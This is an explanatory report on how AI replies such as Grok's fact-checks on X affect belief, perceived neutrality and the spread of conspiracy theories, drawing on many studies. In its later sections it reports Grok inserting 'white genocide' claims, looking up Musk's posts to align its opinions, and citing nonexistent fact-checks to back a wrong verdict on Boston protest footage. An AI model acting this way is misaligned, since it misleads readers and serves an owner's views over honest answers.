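Replies probably slow the spread of a post much less than notes do, because a note stays attached when someone reposts the post and a reply doesn't.

If X attached Grok's answers to posts as it does notes, accurate answers could reduce total reposts by about 31%, twice as much as notes currently do. People ask Grok to verify a post a median of six hours after it goes up, when a typical noted post has had about half of its reposts. Cutting the remaining reposts by 61.2%, as notes do, would produce that reduction.

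Grok can also answer when raters are deadlocked, as they were over the Los Angeles vote count. The approval rule that blocked fifty accurate notes about that count also keeps many bad notes off the platform, and Grok's replies don't need raters' approval. Requiring it would remove most of their advantage in speed and coverage, because raters approve so few of the notes Grok already drafts.

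## What AI-written corrections do to belief

People who read an AI-written fact-check tend to move towards its verdict. In the closest test so far, they moved about as far as people usually do after reading a professional fact-check. AI messages tailored to the reader have lowered firmly held beliefs by 10 points or more. But other experiments found small effects or none, and in one, the gain from an AI fact-checker disappeared within a week.

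### Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity

Renault and colleagues added a preregistered survey experiment on 1,592 Americans to their analysis of requests on X. They measured how the accuracy of participants' beliefs changed after reading fact-checks written by language models, and varied whether participants knew which model had written each one.

The AI fact-checks shifted belief accuracy by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Those studies found changes of roughly 8 to 15 belief points, so the effect of an AI fact-check was probably near that range. The comparison is loose because the experiments were separate and tested different claims. When people knew the fact-checks came from Grok, their responses also split along partisan lines, which the average doesn't show.

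Even 8 points would be well above the 2 to 4 point effect of short Facebook comments. One likely reason is that AI fact-checks include explanations, as do Community Notes, which moved belief by 8 to 10 points.

Rand summarised the result on Bluesky by writing that beliefs shifted in the direction of the fact-check. Readers therefore become more accurate only if the verdict is right. Suppose a reply moves belief *m* points towards its verdict, and a share *p* of verdicts are right. The average change in belief accuracy is then:

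(p × m) − ((1 − p) × m) = m × (2p − 1)

If a reply moves belief by 10 points and 90% of verdicts are right, readers gain 8 points of accuracy on average. They gain 6 points if 80% are right, and nothing if 50% are right. This assumes that people follow wrong verdicts as readily as right ones. That may be too pessimistic, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can increase belief in false claims.

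### Arguing with an AI about a conspiracy theory

The best-known evidence that AI can correct beliefs comes from conversations in which an AI tries to argue someone out of a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested these conversations on 2,190 conspiracy believers. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later.

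To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied parts of the conversation in *Just the Facts*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI model condensed the answer into one statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the belief in three messages, with the participant replying in between, and the participant rated the statement again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or above, and the average first rating was just over 80.

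The first study, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, changed one feature of the conversation or the survey at a time. The second, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared the full conversation with a single message and with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

| Version | What was different | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Standard conversation | – | 10.9 |
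| Just the facts | Instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Messages about half as long | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief first | Participants rated the belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
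| No facts | Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second study** | | |
| Standard conversation | – | 14.6 |
| Single message | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | No mention of the conspiracy theory | 1.4 |

The unrelated chat barely changed belief, so most of the fall in the other groups came from the AI's arguments and not from people giving a less extreme answer the second time.

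The single-message result is the most useful one for understanding public replies. Compared with the unrelated chat, the message lowered belief by about 10 points, an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. The plausible range is 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect occurs without it.

Most of the changes in the first study made no detectable difference, but they may have had effects too small for it to detect. Most groups had between 127 and 164 people, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. For every version except the one without facts, Costello and colleagues put the probability that it kept at least half of the effect at 97% or more.

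### Why facts mattered most

In the version without facts, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Of those who had leaned towards their theory, 5.7% ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation.

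The conversations that worked included many checkable details, such as the horizontal rod along the top of the Apollo flag that held it out. The version without facts averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The researchers also used an AI model to rate the persuasive strategies in each opening message. An increase of one standard deviation in facts and evidence was associated with an extra 4.9-point drop in belief, and the same increase in sources and expert opinion with an extra 3.2-point drop. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy had no clear link with belief change. These are correlations, but they fit the experimental result, and participants who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic.

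Deference to AI as a neutral or well-informed source seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even those with low trust changed theirs by 10.7 points. Telling participants in advance that the AI was meant to persuade them didn't measurably weaken the effect. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

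The instructions for the fact-free version removed several things, including specific facts, named sources and precise wording, so the study can't show which of these matters most. Its result is still a useful guide to the effect of a bare verdict. Subtracting the 1.4-point fall after an unrelated chat leaves a fall of about 2.4 points, close to the effect of short comments on Facebook.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran an experiment with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. AI conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its case to the participant's information or to their values.

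Many of Grok's replies cite only unnamed reports or searches, which puts them somewhere between an argued case and a bare verdict. "Reports confirm this is false" sounds like evidence but gives a reader little to reason with. If specific facts account for most of the persuasive effect, Grok could probably become more persuasive by using its few sentences to give the detail that settles the question.

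### How much carries over to a bystander

The single message in *Just the Facts* worked almost as well as a conversation, but the AI wrote it for one reader, who had just typed out the theory and their reasons for believing it. A public reply addresses the post, and bystanders may believe the claim for other reasons.

Rand gave an example of a good rebuttal in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. Some people think 9/11 was an inside job because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel beams. But steel loses about half its strength at the temperatures the fires reached, so the beams didn't have to melt for the towers to collapse. This is a strong answer for somebody whose belief rests on the beams, but it doesn't address the doubts of a bystander who is suspicious because a third building also collapsed. Grok can't tailor its reply much even to the person who requested it if they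 asked only "is this true?", because the question doesn't show what they find convincing.

The participants' beliefs also had more room to fall, since they averaged over 80 points at the start. A bystander scrolling past a rumour may have only a vague impression that it could be true. Costello and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how strongly people believed their theory, but nobody in the analysis started below 50. If the effect were proportional to starting belief, a message that moved someone from 80 to 70 would move a bystander from 40 to 35.

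The conversations were also longer than a reply of two or three sentences. Even the concise ones averaged 588 words, or nearly 200 words per message, with about six factual claims in each. The shorter reply might have room for one or two.

Tone may matter too. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about experiments, not yet written up, in which a condescending AI was somewhat less persuasive than a neutral or affirming one, but only when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Condescension made no difference when they thought they were talking to an expert. Readers know that Grok's replies come from an AI, so a mocking reply might please the person who requested it but persuade fewer bystanders.

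### AI corrections inside a thread

Two experiments showed people AI corrections in a format more like a social media thread. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) studied 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Most saw a Reddit-like thread in which a user claimed that the vaccine raises the risk of autoimmune disease. In one version, an account called "AI_checker" corrected the claim, and in another, a human user posted the same correction.

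In some threads, another user replied that even if the vaccine was safe, children who aren't having sex don't need it. Those threads ended there, or the bot repeated its first correction, or the bot or a user answered the new claim. A control group saw no thread. The next table converts belief accuracy on the autoimmune claim from a five-point scale to a 0–100 scale.

| What parents saw | Belief accuracy | Difference from control |
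|---|---|---|
| No thread | 56.5 | – |
| False claim, corrected by the bot | 63.3 | +6.8 |
| False claim, corrected by a user | 58.5 | +2.0 |
| Second false claim, no answer | 61.5 | +5.0 |
| Second false claim, bot repeats itself | 60.5 | +4.0 |
| Second false claim, bot answers it | 61.8 | +5.3 |
| Second false claim, user answers it | 62.5 | +6.0 |

Only the bot's single correction left parents significantly better informed than the control group, which saw neither the false claim nor a correction. The correction therefore did more than offset the effect of the false claim.

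Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became resistant to change once a second false claim appeared, but the figures for the first claim don't show much of a reversal. Parents who saw the longer threads were still 4 to 6 points more accurate than the control group. The sampling error on each difference is nearly 3 points, so the gain may have shrunk slightly or not at all. The corrections had no measurable effect on the second claim, where parents who saw the bot's answer were exactly as accurate as those who saw no thread.

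The experiment doesn't show that bots correct people's beliefs better than other users do, either, since the difference between the bot and the user was not significant. Only 46% to 60% of participants correctly recalled who had posted the first correction. None of the corrections changed how parents felt about the vaccine, which fits the evidence from human fact-checks that beliefs are easier to change than attitudes.

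Attitudes can change after a long exchange. The Wall Street Journal describes an experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. AI conversations about these theories also led people to see Jewish people more favourably. One participant's belief that Jews control the media fell from 89 to 20 after the AI listed major media companies that Jews do not own. A short public reply is unlikely to have a similar effect.

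In the second experiment, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants judged whether a statement was true and gave their reasons. They then saw what a few others had written and could revise their judgement. For some participants, one of those others was a personalised bot that appeared only as "Player 11". Participants could later choose whom to follow or unfollow. The bots can improve a network's belief accuracy, but they had two advantages over Grok. They adapted their messages to the reader, and they looked like any other player.

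An accurate public reply that contains a specific fact might move a bystander who reads it by 4 to 8 belief points in a survey. This estimate is higher than the 2 to 4 points suggested by human comments, mainly because of the results from Renault and Tang, and lower than the 10 points for a tailored message. The effect on X would be smaller than in a survey, since many people who have the reply on their screen won't read it properly.

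Rand's group has started building bots that work this way. He told The Wall Street Journal that the bots answer when someone tags them under a post on Bluesky, a rival to X, and that people who open the comments may see the answer. Versions for X and Facebook were on the way.

### When AI fact-checks don't help

Before leading the PolitiFact test of language models, Matthew DeVerna studied how AI fact-checks affect readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, he and his colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The study had 2,159 participants, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false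 ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

The 90% figure covers only false headlines, though, and a model that called every headline false would score 100% on that test.

An earlier version of the paper, *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), reports that ChatGPT's fact-checks did harm in two ways. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and they believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

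The harm from uncertain answers is relevant to Grok because it often gives mixed verdicts. If readers take "this is partly true" or "I can't confirm this" as support, a cautious answer about a false post could make the post more believable. For example, Grok repeatedly said it couldn't verify the story about the Iranian general, which may have led some people to think the story could be true.

ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations behind the models that answer on X and Threads, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. How people respond to an error depends less on the model. The study is therefore still good evidence that readers follow wrong verdicts and misread uncertain ones, but weak evidence of how often this happens now.

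Strong prior beliefs may also limit the effect. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave participants in two studies a piece of misinformation about gun control along with an automated fact-check, and they describe the results as showing limits on AI-based corrections. This seems to conflict with the large effects on committed conspiracy believers, but those participants got several hundred words of argument about their own reasons. An automated verdict on a subject such as gun control offers much less argument to people who are just as attached to their beliefs.

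### How long the effects last

The drop in belief after the 2024 debunking conversations lasted for two months without much change. The effects of public replies could add up over time if they were as durable, but other evidence suggests that they aren't.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested AI fact-checks of real photographs with false captions in the United States, India and Singapore. Each participant saw source links alone, a written explanation, a chatbot that guided them through five checking steps, or no fact-check. The main analysis covered about 2,200 people. The paper's "discernment" measure is an average accuracy score for each item, which this report calls belief accuracy.

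| | Immediate effect on belief accuracy | Change over the next week, compared with no fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | d = 0.02 | +0.4 points |
| Written explanation | d = 0.04 | −0.4 points |
| Chatbot | d = 0.10 | −2.5 points |

Only the chatbot's immediate effect was statistically significant. It was small, at about 1.8 belief points, and the later fall was large enough to cancel it. All three kinds of fact-check also made people slightly less willing to share false claims at first (d ≈ 0.12 for each), so simple links did as well as a conversation on that measure.

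Jaidka and colleagues think the decline after using the chatbot was real and specific to conversation, and that it happened because people trusted the verdict without learning how to check a claim themselves. They found the sharpest falls in India and Singapore, and in India the decline extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed. They may be right, but the combined estimate just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09), and results differed between countries and between ways of running the analysis. The researchers also cite statistical power calculated from the observed effects, which adds little to the p-values. It is safer to conclude that the gain had gone after a week than that the chatbot left people worse off.

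The written explanation is the condition most like a public reply, and it had no clear effect even at the start. The test was also hard because the photographs were real, the false captions were often about minor events, and participants hadn't shown any sign of believing the captions beforehand.

Other studies of lasting effects have mixed results. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written material to prepare them for false claims about the 2024 election, either as an article or in a chatbot conversation. The researchers still found an effect in follow-up surveys one to three weeks later. Jaidka and colleagues cite a much smaller study in which 67 people spent a month checking news with a persuasive AI. Their accuracy rose while they had the AI, but four weeks after they lost access, it was lower than when they started.

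The kind of belief probably explains much of the difference. People who have long believed a conspiracy theory have reasons for it, and a message that undermines those reasons changes something they had thought about. Readers haven't given the same thought to a claim in a passing post, so there is less to change and less to remember. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* also measured the same belief each time, while Jaidka's experiment partly tested whether people had become better at judging new claims.

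Most queried posts are more like the captioned photographs than a cherished theory, so the best guess is that reading one AI reply affects a bystander as much as a short human correction would, and that most of the effect fades within a week or two. The exception may be a reply that happens to answer a reason the reader already had for believing the claim.

### The studies by closeness to a public reply

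The next table lists the main experiments from most to least like reading a public AI reply. Changes are in belief points unless noted.

| Study | What participants saw | Main difference from a public reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Fact-checks by language models, including Grok | Survey participants, not people scrolling through a thread | Similar to professional fact-checks |
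| Tang and colleagues | A bot's correction in a Reddit-like thread | One topic, and a correction known to be accurate | +6.8 in accuracy; 4 to 6, not significant, after a second false claim |
| *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* | ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines | A much older model | No significant gain in discernment |
| Jaidka and colleagues | A written explanation or a chatbot | A survey about photographs with false captions | Written: no clear effect. Chatbot: +1.8 in accuracy, gone after a week |
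| *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* | Messages from a bot among other players | Personalised, and the bot looked like a player | Can raise accuracy |
| Costello and colleagues, single message | One message about the reader's own belief | Tailored, and readers were committed believers | About −10 in belief |
| Costello and colleagues, conversation | Three AI messages, with replies in between | Tailored and interactive | About −13 in belief |
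| Hopkins and colleagues | An AI conversation about the reader's own claim of election fraud | Tailored and interactive, and all participants were Republicans who believed such claims | Larger fall in belief than after a simple statement that the claim was wrong |

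## Whether readers see the AI as neutral

Knowing only that an AI worked on a fact-check seems to change the fact-check's effect on readers very little, but Republicans and Democrats respond differently when they know the AI was Grok. Bystanders on X always know this because Grok's name appears above every reply.

### Trusting the machine or the argument

There are two main explanations for why people believe an AI's fact-check. One is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine is objective because it has no party or grudge. If this is the main reason, a verdict without supporting facts should persuade people, and the same text should persuade them more when they think a machine wrote it. The other explanation is that people respond to the facts and reasons in the message. In that case, who they think wrote it should hardly matter, and a verdict alone should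 have little effect.

The debunking conversations probably worked mainly through their arguments, since they lost most of their effect without facts and trust in AI made only a small difference. But those participants read hundreds of words about something they cared about. Someone who glances at a two-sentence reply has less argument to weigh and may rely more on who wrote it.

In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury ran three experiments with 3,978 people, varying what they told readers about the source of a fact-check. They told some readers that it was human work, and others that an AI had written it or had retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks still improved people's ability to tell true from false when they knew about the AI, even among people who had no positive attitude to AI beforehand. This falls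 short of the machine heuristic, which predicts that fact-checks work better when readers know an AI was involved. However, in some cases Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew about the AI.

People may apply the machine heuristic and still have a low opinion of AI's work. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, showed 480 people fact-checks from a human, an AI, or the two together. Both the AI and the joint fact-checks triggered the heuristic more strongly than the human ones did. Yet people rated the AI's fact-checks lower in quality and felt more negative about them, while they rated the joint work higher. If the two reactions roughly cancel out, that would explain why Chae and Tewksbury found so little change. The experiment also varied the topic and the style of correction, which left only about 40 people for each combination.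 It measured opinions of the fact-check, not belief in the claim.

Bystanders might see a Grok reply that cites a named fact-checker as joint work and give it some of the extra credibility that joint work gets, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, offer stronger evidence that readers see the AI as neutral. They asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and others saw a media bias rating from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage as left, centre or right. A third group saw the GroundNews ratings reversed, and a control group saw neither. The GroundNews ratings raised belief in headlines that matched the reader's politics and had much less effect on belief in the others.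 ChatGPT's assessments affected liberals, moderates and conservatives more evenly.

The comparison is not a fair test of the two sources, though, because they gave different information. A bias rating shows which side a story comes from, so readers predictably responded according to their own side, whereas ChatGPT judged whether the headline was accurate. ChatGPT's labels were also not random. The headlines it called accurate may have looked more plausible to everyone, which would make the labels seem more persuasive than they were. Politics still made some difference, with liberals reacting most strongly when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate.

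### Distrust of fact-checkers

An AI could also do well because some readers distrust the alternatives. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann recruited 1,450 American Republicans in September 2025 and showed them a simulated Facebook-like site. Each person saw 17 posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them false. Each false post was equally likely to carry no label or a label from fact-checkers, other users or AI. Hegemann measured how often people liked, shared or commented on the false posts.

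| Label on the false post | Chance that a participant engaged | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Fact-checkers | 56.5% | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | 2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | 2.3 |

The AI label beat the fact-checkers' label by 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant difference. It did not significantly beat the label from other users, which stood in for Community Notes. Republicans are more likely to be discounting professional fact-checkers than trusting AI because it is a machine, since that trust should have made the AI label beat both. In a 2019 survey that Hegemann cites, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side.

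Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than both fact-checkers and other users, but the experiment didn't measure perceived bias or belief. It also counted a comment attacking a false post as engagement, just like a like. A 2020 experiment found that an AI label made Republicans more willing to share false news. Opinions of AI may have changed a good deal since then and could change again.

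Overall, the arguments in these experiments accounted for most of the effect on belief, and the source mattered mainly when readers had a reason to distrust it. The experiments all named either AI in general or ChatGPT, neither of which is as closely tied to one politically active owner as Grok is.

### What changes when the AI is Grok

In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, participants who were told which model had written the fact-checks split along party lines in their responses to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. A general dislike of AI can't explain this, since Perplexity is also an AI. The obvious explanation is Grok's connection to Musk, though Grok's record of public controversies may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two.

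Republicans were presumably more receptive, since they also ask Grok for more fact-checks. If an accurate reply from Grok moved Republicans 10 belief points and Democrats 5, for example, the gap between the parties could narrow or widen, depending on which party believed the claim more to begin with.

| False claim popular with | Republicans' belief | Democrats' belief | Gap between the parties |
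|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60 → 50 | 30 → 25 | 30 → 25 |
| Democrats | 30 → 20 | 60 → 55 | 30 → 35 |

Grok would do the most good on false claims popular among Republicans, and users ask about many of them. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request fact-checks of posts by Republicans. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Republicans therefore often use Grok to question posts from their own side, and a verdict from a source they trust has the best chance of changing minds about those posts.

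The same pattern could reduce that trust. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which agrees with earlier research that used professional fact-checkers and ratings by ordinary people. A Republican who follows Grok's verdicts will see it reject posts from their own side more often than posts from the other side.

### Arbiter, ally, opponent or stooge

Requests in real threads also show how people regard Grok. Mei and colleagues read about 1,000 exchanges, identified ten roles that Grok played, and had an AI model assign one role to each of the 41,735 interactions in their dataset.

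| Role | How users treat Grok | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | As a source of general information | 34.6% |
| Advocate | As an ally who will back up their point | 19.4% |
| Adversary | As an opponent to argue with | 12.2% |
| Truth Arbiter | As a judge of a contested claim | 11.2% |
| Platform Guardian | As a defender of accuracy or good behaviour on X | 5.3% |
| Stooge | As a mouthpiece for Musk, the left or the mainstream media | 5.0% |
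| Four other roles | For example, as a creative partner | 12.4% |

Users treated Grok as an ally or an opponent nearly three times as often as they treated it as a judge. That doesn't mean they thought it was biased, since calling on Grok for support makes the most sense if other people in the thread will accept what it says. Some users also quoted its earlier replies to support their arguments.

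A partisan user's questions can make a fair answer look one-sided. One user repeatedly asked Grok for lists of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten names at a time, and used the lists in an argument. Even if every name was correct, the lists wouldn't show bystanders how many vaccinated people had died. Other users signaled the answer they wanted by starting their questions with phrases such as "am I not right that".

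Mei and colleagues saw little flattery from Grok, which often defended an answer when a user objected. It sometimes apologised and changed its position, for example after describing a source it had relied on as biased. A bystander might see such a reversal as honesty or as proof that Grok gives in to pressure.

People who called Grok a stooge disagreed about whom it served. Some said Musk, while others said that left-wing ideology or the mainstream media had captured it, often after it rejected a conspiracy theory. Accounts with patriotic or conservative profiles ranked among the top three groups both for treating Grok as an adversary and for treating it as a stooge. Yet they also used it as an advocate in about 30% of their exchanges, one of the highest shares of any group.

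These roles describe how requesters behaved, and in English only. Bystanders who read the replies without posting may see Grok quite differently.

### Personal attacks on people who correct others

If other users see Grok as neutral, asking it to check a claim could draw fewer personal attacks than disputing the claim oneself. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok, on subjects such as vaccines, election denial and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the poster, compared with none of the 50 Grok corrections.

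The gap is too large to be due to chance, but much of it may come from how Caramancion chose and compared the corrections. The sample included only corrections that had received at least one reply, so the 72% is the attack rate among those. If only one human correction in ten gets a reply, then out of 1,000 corrections, 100 would get replies and 72 would be attacked, a rate of about 7%.

The rule may also have affected the two groups differently. When a user tags Grok, Grok's answer is a reply to that user. Unless Caramancion ignored those answers when applying the rule, the sample could include requests that no human responded to, which could not have drawn an attack. More than half of the Grok answers that Mei and colleagues collected had no replies.

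Caramancion also did not assign people at random to use Grok, and people who ask it may be more polite or choose calmer threads. The Grok group included users who had only asked whether a post was true, which is less provocative than telling a stranger they are wrong. Insults aimed at Grok didn't count as attacks on the user, though about 8% of the interactions that Mei and colleagues studied involved criticism of Grok. Even if the comparison were otherwise fair, with only 50 cases the true attack rate for Grok corrections could be as high as 7%.

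It is still plausible that Grok draws some of the hostility away from people who question false posts, which might make more people willing to question them. The study didn't measure whether anyone who read the corrections changed their mind.

### Musk's influence on the answers

Grok's owner has given readers reasons to doubt Grok's independence. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk publicly called the answer false, complained that Grok was repeating the legacy media and said he was working on it.

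In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a contentious subject such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that because the model could identify xAI as its maker, it looked up what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. xAI then changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is right, Musk's views affected Grok's answers even though nobody had told it to copy him.

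Some instructions do push Grok in a particular direction. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of Grok 4's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's question. It includes an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. But it also includes instructions to look for a non-partisan viewpoint when a user demands a partisan answer to a subjective political question, and not to trust outside sources about Grok's own preferences.

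Grok has also continued to contradict its owner's side. The June answer is one example, but the ratings that Renault and colleagues collected between February and September 2025 are stronger evidence because they cover many posts. If Musk's politics had controlled Grok's verdicts, Grok should have rated Republican posts more favorably than Perplexity did, yet both rated them inaccurate more often than Democratic posts. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller tilt, or one limited to the subjects Musk cares about most.

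A Democrat who thinks Grok speaks for Musk might find it unusually convincing when it contradicts him. This seems untested, and the effect would apply only to the minority of posts where Musk has a known position.

### Perceived and actual neutrality

A fact-checker can look biased even when it is neutral. Suppose politicians from two parties make 100 claims per party, and 40 of one party's claims are false, compared with 20 of the other's. A perfect fact-checker would rule against the first party twice as often, and that party's supporters might reasonably suspect bias if they saw only the verdicts. The proper test of neutrality is whether the fact-checker makes mistakes against both parties at the same rate.

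That test needs a reliable answer for every claim, and the existing samples are too small. If half of the 188 posts that fact-checkers rated for Renault and colleagues came from each party, chance alone could make agreement differ between the parties by up to about 14 percentage points, so a fairly serious bias could go unnoticed.

Critics on the right argue that AI models in general lean left. Issues & Insights (2026), a conservative-leaning opinion site, cites several studies, including one from the Brookings Institution in 2023 that found a clear left-leaning bias in many of ChatGPT's answers. To these critics, Grok is either a needed alternative or biased in the same way. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans judged models' answers to contentious political questions. Among the major models released by late summer 2025, they rated Grok the most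 left-wing, and even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports another study, which found little difference between Grok's judgements and those of its rivals.

Critics on the left point to Musk. Vice President JD Vance had warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (December 2026), Molloy replied that Vance seemed to exempt Musk, the one owner who had been caught doing it.

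The newest test supports Molloy's side, at least for opinions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

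OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface and a forced question, and the consumer apps did refuse to answer. But *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who heads Convovo, later got the apps to answer with simple prompts. Their choices largely matched the earlier ones.

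Much of Grok's slant seems to have come from its search results, which included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X itself in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no access to the web. The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users could not see. Slanted sources could affect factual verdicts in public replies as well as choices of candidate.

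The tests conflict partly because they examined different versions of Grok. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast rated an ethnonationalist claim 70 to 75 out of 100 for credibility. Grok 3 rated it 30 and the standard Grok 4 rated it 24, much like models from other companies. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July answered a simulated strongly liberal user's questions about abortion. On the study's scale, the average position was 9.24 for Grok 3 and 4.41 for Grok 4.3, although Grok took a position in fewer than a third of its answers.

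Both sides could therefore be right about the versions they have in mind. Models may pick up a leftward lean from their training text, and an owner may then push one of them to the right. None of these tests measured the public verdicts Grok gives when users ask it about a post, which usually concern whether something happened, not whom to vote for. The agreement Wack and Warren found between Grok's clear verdicts and Perplexity's is more relevant to those. It suggests that a slant in Grok's opinions need not carry over to most of its factual verdicts, though the check didn't separate posts by party and would miss any bias that Grok and Perplexity share.

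## How replies can spread conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory is a claim that people secretly worked together to bring something about. Reporters have documented two ways Grok has helped spread such theories on X. It has wrongly confirmed claims that people treated as evidence of deception, and changes to its instructions have led it to bring up conspiracy theories in many threads at once. Users also word their questions to get support for a theory, though nobody seems to have counted how often this works. A correct reply might also spread a theory by repeating it or drawing more attention to the post, but this is conjecture.

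### A wrong answer as evidence

On 18 October 2025, MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a crowd filling Boston Common during the nationwide "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration. Zesty Walnut Grackle, an AI bot that writes Community Notes, drafted a note that wrongly dated the footage to 2017. The draft led to a post by Ted Cruz that was later deleted. X never displayed the note, but BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that Grok had repeatedly called the footage old and had apparently relied on the draft (quoted in The Alaska Current, 2025).

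The draft did not allege any deception. It even acknowledged that tens of thousands of people had attended the rally, according to Lead Stories' fact-check of the footage (2025). But one X account posted the clip with what appears to be a screenshot of the draft, using the wrong date as evidence that MSNBC had deliberately faked a massive turnout. The account called the broadcast the "biggest FRAUD in American history."

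The claim was easy to disprove, since four Boston-area television stations and one in New Hampshire had shown similar views of the crowd that day (PolitiFact, 2025). Yet Grok gave the wrong date for about two days, citing the draft Community Note and "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist (That's Nonsense, *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, 2025). A bystander could have counted the note, the fact-checks and Grok's verdict as separate evidence, when all of it probably came from one bot's mistake. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the bot later posted a correction.

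It is less clear how much Grok's replies added to the spread. According to That's Nonsense, politicians based their posts on Grok's answers. But several of the posts PolitiFact examined cited screenshots of the draft note as evidence, and PolitiFact concluded only that Grok might have contributed. Nobody measured how many people came to believe the claim.

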